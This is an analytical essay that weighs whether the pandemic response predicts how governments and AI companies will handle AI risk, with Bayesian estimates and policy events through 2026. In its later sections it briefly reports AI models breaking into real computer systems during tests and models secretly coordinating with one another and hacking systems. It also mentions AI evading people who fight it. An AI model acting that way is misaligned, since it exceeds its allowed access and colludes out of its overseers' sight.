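Another commenter gave the example of nuclear weapons. Governments have much stronger reasons to want them than to want altered viruses, yet very few countries have them.

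Most of these problems were easier than AI in that few people wanted to keep what was being banned or fixed. Almost nobody wanted to keep the Y2K bug, for instance. One commenter recalled a researcher's finding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Nuclear weapons are an exception because countries did want them, but the two superpowers were strong enough to hold other countries back, and they kept their own arsenals.

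Sputnik and the atomic bomb also suggest that governments may take a warning about a technology seriously and respond by developing it faster. The American government built an atomic bomb after physicists warned that one was possible.

Restrictions on pathogen research since 2022 weaken Soares's argument somewhat. The American funding limits of May 2025 show that a government can curb such research, so his description of the government response as "approximately nothing" is out of date. But the limits came five years after the pandemic began, and they do little about laboratories that take no federal money. A similar limit on federal funding for AI would miss most of the companies that build the leading models.

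It is also unclear how hard anyone had campaigned for a ban on gain-of-function research. One commenter could not name a single effective-altruist project aimed at the issue. If few people tried, the absence of a ban is weak evidence of how governments respond to pressure. Another reader replied that the lack of effort was itself discouraging, since it suggested that advocates would also neglect useful policies on AI.

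Bensinger had a better answer to the suggestion that governments ignored the warning because they believed the virus came from animals. He pointed out that governments had also neglected vaccine research, which protects people wherever a virus comes from. He added that an early AI accident would probably resemble the worst danger even less than a natural pandemic resembles a laboratory leak. He doubted that officials would see such an accident as a warning about the worst danger if they could not see a natural pandemic as a warning about leaks.

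### The variation between countries

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who had seen government decision-making from the inside, drew a more hopeful lesson. He thought early responses ranged from highly incompetent, as in the United States, to quite competent, as in Taiwan, and he credited Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland with mostly sensible early decisions. He estimated that a good early response was only one to two standard deviations better than the typical one.

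If the quality of countries' responses followed a bell curve, about 16% of the world's 195 or so countries (31) would be at least one standard deviation above the average, and about 2% (4) would be at least two. A good response was therefore unusual but clearly achievable.

Kulveit thought that several things had made the difference:

- an adviser who understood the problem and had leaders' attention when they panicked
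- experience with SARS
- how far people trusted institutions rather than their neighbors
- technical capacity
- a government's ability to carry out many tasks quickly

Experience with SARS won't help with AI, but he thought that advice and technical capacity could both be better than in 2020. He also noted that COVID-19 never threatened governments themselves, and some gained power from it. Leaders may take AI more seriously if they come to see it as a threat to the state.

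Wei Dai replied that AI is a harder problem, so a government that could barely manage a pandemic might still fail to manage AI. People can picture how a virus spreads, and they have lived through epidemics before. Good masks and closed borders cost far less than anything that would control AI. A virus cannot plan ways to evade the people fighting it, as an AI might. AI also raises divisive questions that COVID-19 did not, such as who should control the systems and whether they deserve rights.

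Kulveit disagreed that the pandemic was easy to understand. Many officials grasped roughly how infection works but not how fast an epidemic grows. His team made an educational game about this growth, and some policymakers said it helped them understand it after a year of the pandemic. This difficulty supports his case less than he suggests, because AI progress can also be exponential.

A good government could protect its own people from COVID-19 even when other governments failed, as Taiwan did by keeping deaths low while the virus spread almost everywhere else. Taiwan could not protect itself in the same way from a dangerous AI system built in another country.

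Suppose two countries lead AI development and each has a 30% chance of controlling it well. If both must succeed and their chances are independent, the chance of safety is 9%. If one is enough, it is 51%. If the second country copies the first, the chance is 30% either way. Kulveit says most governments copy others in a new crisis, so the first country to act could matter a great deal.

One good government might be enough if it controlled something that every other country needs. Only a few countries make the most advanced computer chips and the machines that produce them, and one of Soares's critics argued that these countries could shape AI development everywhere for a time. No country had comparable control over the course of the pandemic. Variation between countries is therefore encouraging mainly if the good governments are the ones with that kind of control over AI.

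### Excessive caution and emergency powers

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, saw the pandemic partly as evidence that societies are wary of new technology. In an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he listed vaccines, nuclear power, genetic engineering and geoengineering as useful technologies that strong opposition has slowed. If AI provokes similar opposition, it may advance more slowly than its builders would like.

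Yudkowsky accused Ngo of describing a massive failure in a way that would make it sound like the right response next time. A reader added that a world that really feared new technology would have seen gain-of-function research as an obvious thing to stop. Ngo accepted that opposition to new technology is far from rational. He said he thought it might be an important factor, but was not predicting that societies would ban AI.

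The FDA's caution over vaccines, which probably led to avoidable deaths in December 2020, supports Ngo's view to some extent. An equally cautious regulator might be useful for AI, where releasing a dangerous system could do much more harm than waiting a month.

But leaders were less wary of technologies they wanted. Operation Warp Speed shows how fast the American government can move when it wants something, and President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Caution like the FDA's is therefore more likely to slow AI in hospitals than to slow the development of the most powerful models.

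Roger Bate, in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, fears that governments will overreact to AI. He writes for the Brownstone Institute, which campaigns against pandemic restrictions. In his account, governments met the pandemic's uncertainty with extreme measures, treated dissent as immoral and rarely admitted mistakes. He expects them to use fear of AI to justify permanent control over computing, research and information. He argues that companies at least face lawsuits, competitors and damage to their reputations, while a government can call its failures necessary and keep the evidence secret.

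Bate is right that officials often sounded too certain, as they did about masks, and some vaccine mandates lasted too long. But most of the emergency powers ended. Britain lifted its last restrictions in May 2022, and since then the more common problem has been neglect of pandemic preparedness, as with the nearly empty White House pandemic office.

Lawsuits and competition are also a poor defense against the worst risks. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses, so the company has too little reason to prevent the accident. Bate's argument is a better case for time limits and open evidence than against oversight.

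*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a forum post that looks back over the whole pandemic, argues that readers should expect neither the best nor the worst outcome from AI. COVID-19 ended in partial solutions, with the virus still spreading, and the post predicts the same for AI. It describes scenarios that require great competence, such as a worldwide ban, as unlikely, and predicts that misinformation will spread once AI becomes a political issue. Wei Dai had also predicted in 2020 that AI risk would become politicized, and feared that a dangerous AI would easily find human allies.

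The main flaw in planning for the median outcome, as a commenter pointed out, is that a middling response to AI might end in extinction, which would make the median outcome the same as the worst one. A middling response to a pandemic, by contrast, means many avoidable deaths and then recovery.

The pandemic's successes are only a partial guide to AI risk. The clearest ones combined several attempts with a reliable test of which had worked. Several companies are trying to align AI, but they have no test as clear as counting infections in a vaccine trial, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere.

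### How far should the pandemic move an estimate?

Some of this disagreement is about the evidence, and some is about what people believed before the pandemic. Bayes' rule separates the two. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 50% means odds of 1 and 20% means odds of 1/4. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

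Governments' delay in early 2020 is evidence about whether they will control dangerous AI well enough and soon enough. Suppose a delay that long had a 40% chance of happening if they will, and an 80% chance if they won't. The likelihood ratio is 1/2, so someone who thought adequate control was 50% likely before considering the delay would lower that to 33%.

The table extends this to three pieces of evidence. The ratios are only illustrations, and none of the writers above proposed them.

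| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late action and skipped precautions in early 2020 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Good responses in some countries, and fast vaccines | 1 | 3/2 | 5/2 |
| Weak reforms and patchy limits on dangerous research | 1/4 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| All three multiplied | 1/16 | 3/8 | 8/5 |
| New estimate, starting from 50% | 6% | 27% | 62% |
| New estimate, starting from 10% | 0.7% | 4% | 15% |

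A pessimist gives the good pandemic responses no weight, because AI is so much harder to handle that success against a virus is no evidence of success with AI. An optimist thinks that even governments capable of handling AI would often have responded badly in early 2020, so the failures only slightly lower the odds that governments will handle AI well.

The starting point matters as much as the evidence. An optimist who started at 10% reaches only 15%, below someone who started at 50% and took the middle view. Soares and Bensinger, for example, thought AI was too hard for governments before the pandemic began, and Bensinger said the conclusion hardly needed more data.

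Multiplying the ratios is also valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Late action in 2020 and weak reform afterwards may both come from leaders who neglect distant risks. If so, anyone who already knows about the first should be less surprised by the second, and multiplying both ratios would count the same weakness twice. Without the third row, the pessimist would be at 20% instead of 6%, the middle reader at 43% and the optimist at 67%.

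Kokotajlo objects that COVID-19 is only one example, which implies that these ratios should all be close to 1. That seems right when comparing a pandemic with a technology that people build on purpose, so the middle column is more believable than the other two.

### How governments and companies have responded to AI

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million AI taskforce, which it said it had modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister, as Kate Bingham had at the Vaccine Taskforce. Within months the AI taskforce became a permanent body, now called the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

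Sammy Martin saw this as support for the strong reaction he had described in 2020. In late 2023 he wrote that governments had done little about AI because officials had not yet understood the evidence, and that observers had mistaken this for an inability to act. The institute planned to test whether models could deceive people, although no serious accident of that kind had yet occurred. This fits the optimistic reading well, because Britain copied something that had worked and acted on a forecast.

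The Vaccine Taskforce could sign contracts and get vaccines in return, but the institute based on it cannot make a company fix a dangerous model. In November 2026 the prime minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering the institute's help. The American equivalent has about $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

In the summer of 2026, AI companies had several warning shots. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had broken into real computer systems during four security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that OpenAI's models had secretly coordinated with one another and hacked real systems. OpenAI slowed work on its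 most advanced models.

Two of Soares's critics had predicted something like this. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in 2022 that he hoped warning shots would change the behavior of AI companies that already took the risk seriously, and that he had never expected them to work mainly through governments. Shah said much the same.

Albergotti thinks companies will deal with such problems because customers won't buy unreliable products. That is a good reason to expect them to fix frequent, visible failures, but a weaker reason to expect them to prevent a rare disaster, since a product can work well for years before one happens. A company that slows down alone also gives its rivals a chance to catch up.

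The incidents also bear on two quick forecasts from the discussion of Soares's post. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%. If one came, he gave an 80% chance that companies would shift their efforts substantially towards safety, and a 70% chance that this would be enough. Multiplying these gives less than 6%. Eli Lifland put the chance of a warning shot at 75%, but he gave only a 50% chance that safety advocates would have a good plan ready, 35% that they would have the influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan would turn a disaster into a good outcome. Multiplying these gives about 0.7%.

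If the events of 2026 count as a warning shot, the probability of one becomes 100% in both forecasts, which raises Larsen's estimate to 56% and Lifland's to only 0.9%. They therefore disagreed far more about what a warning shot could achieve than about whether one would happen. OpenAI's slowdown is some evidence for Larsen's view, though he had imagined a much bigger change, with companies moving most of their resources into alignment.

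Congress reacted more slowly. In September 2026, members of both parties were alarmed, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senator John Kennedy was preparing a "kill switch" bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that none of the proposals had a timetable for a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that 11 AI bills had passed through committee in the House over the summer and none had reached the floor.

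By 4 December, Congress had three serious bills on the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Congress's failure to pass a law by then, despite clear warnings, fits Krakovna's reading better than Martin's. But three months is a short time for Congress, and support from both parties counts against the prediction that AI would quickly become a partisan issue.

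The Trump administration acted without a new law, using export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An analysis that October by the legal publication Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. One of the bills, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

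These controls are the best evidence against Soares's doubt that governments would restrain an industry with so much money at stake. They also fit Ngo's view that societies may slow a new technology, although in this case the government also wants to win a race to develop it.

Bate could also cite these controls as support, because officials improvised a broad power from rules meant for exports. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework. Controls that depend on one administration can also disappear as easily as the White House pandemic office emptied. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, but a later president who disagrees about the danger could end the controls.

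Two proposals came on 30 November 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI, and that Britain would use its year leading the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what it should cover:

- AI that does what people want, with people able to notice problems and step in
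- openness about risks and quick reports of incidents
- independent checks on developers
- AI that serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The government has added £500 million for testing advanced models and for cyber-defenses, including protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

Burnham cited advice from the AI Security Institute, which believes, but is not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. In February 2020, British ministers failed to act on an uncertain warning. But this time there was also a shock, as a cyberattack had just disrupted Britain's welfare department, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools.

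The timetable is the compact's weak point. Burnham hopes leaders will sign it at a summit in November 2027, but the closest case from the pandemic, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, still binds nobody more than six years after the first outbreak. The American government left WHO during those negotiations, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails on AI. The British proposal therefore fits the optimistic view that one government can learn, but gives little reason to drop the pessimistic view of how governments cooperate.

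The other proposal came from OpenAI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had suggested an international organization that could slow development when necessary, and Anthropic had asked for an option to pause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

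The OpenAI proposal is the kind of prevention Shah had in mind, and it comes from a company that profits from AI. It also addresses one of Yudkowsky's traps, in which an AI company that stops alone may lose its lead. Few of the pandemic failures were traps of this kind, so they provide little evidence about whether people can escape one, though the stalled annex to the WHO agreement is discouraging. For now, the proposal is only a nonbinding invitation.

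Direct evidence about AI should count for more than an analogy with a virus. The release controls and OpenAI's slowdown went further than Soares's argument suggested, but he would have predicted the lack of any new federal law or binding international agreement. If this record is twice as likely if governments will cope as if they won't, the middle estimate rises from 27% to 43% and the pessimistic one from 6% to 11%. If it is only half as likely, the middle estimate falls to 16%.

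A ratio slightly above 1 seems fairest, because the fastest actions so far are also the easiest to reverse. A federal law or a signed compact with independent checks would justify a higher ratio. If Congress passes none of the three bills and the G20 summit produces only a statement of principles, the ratio should fall below 1.
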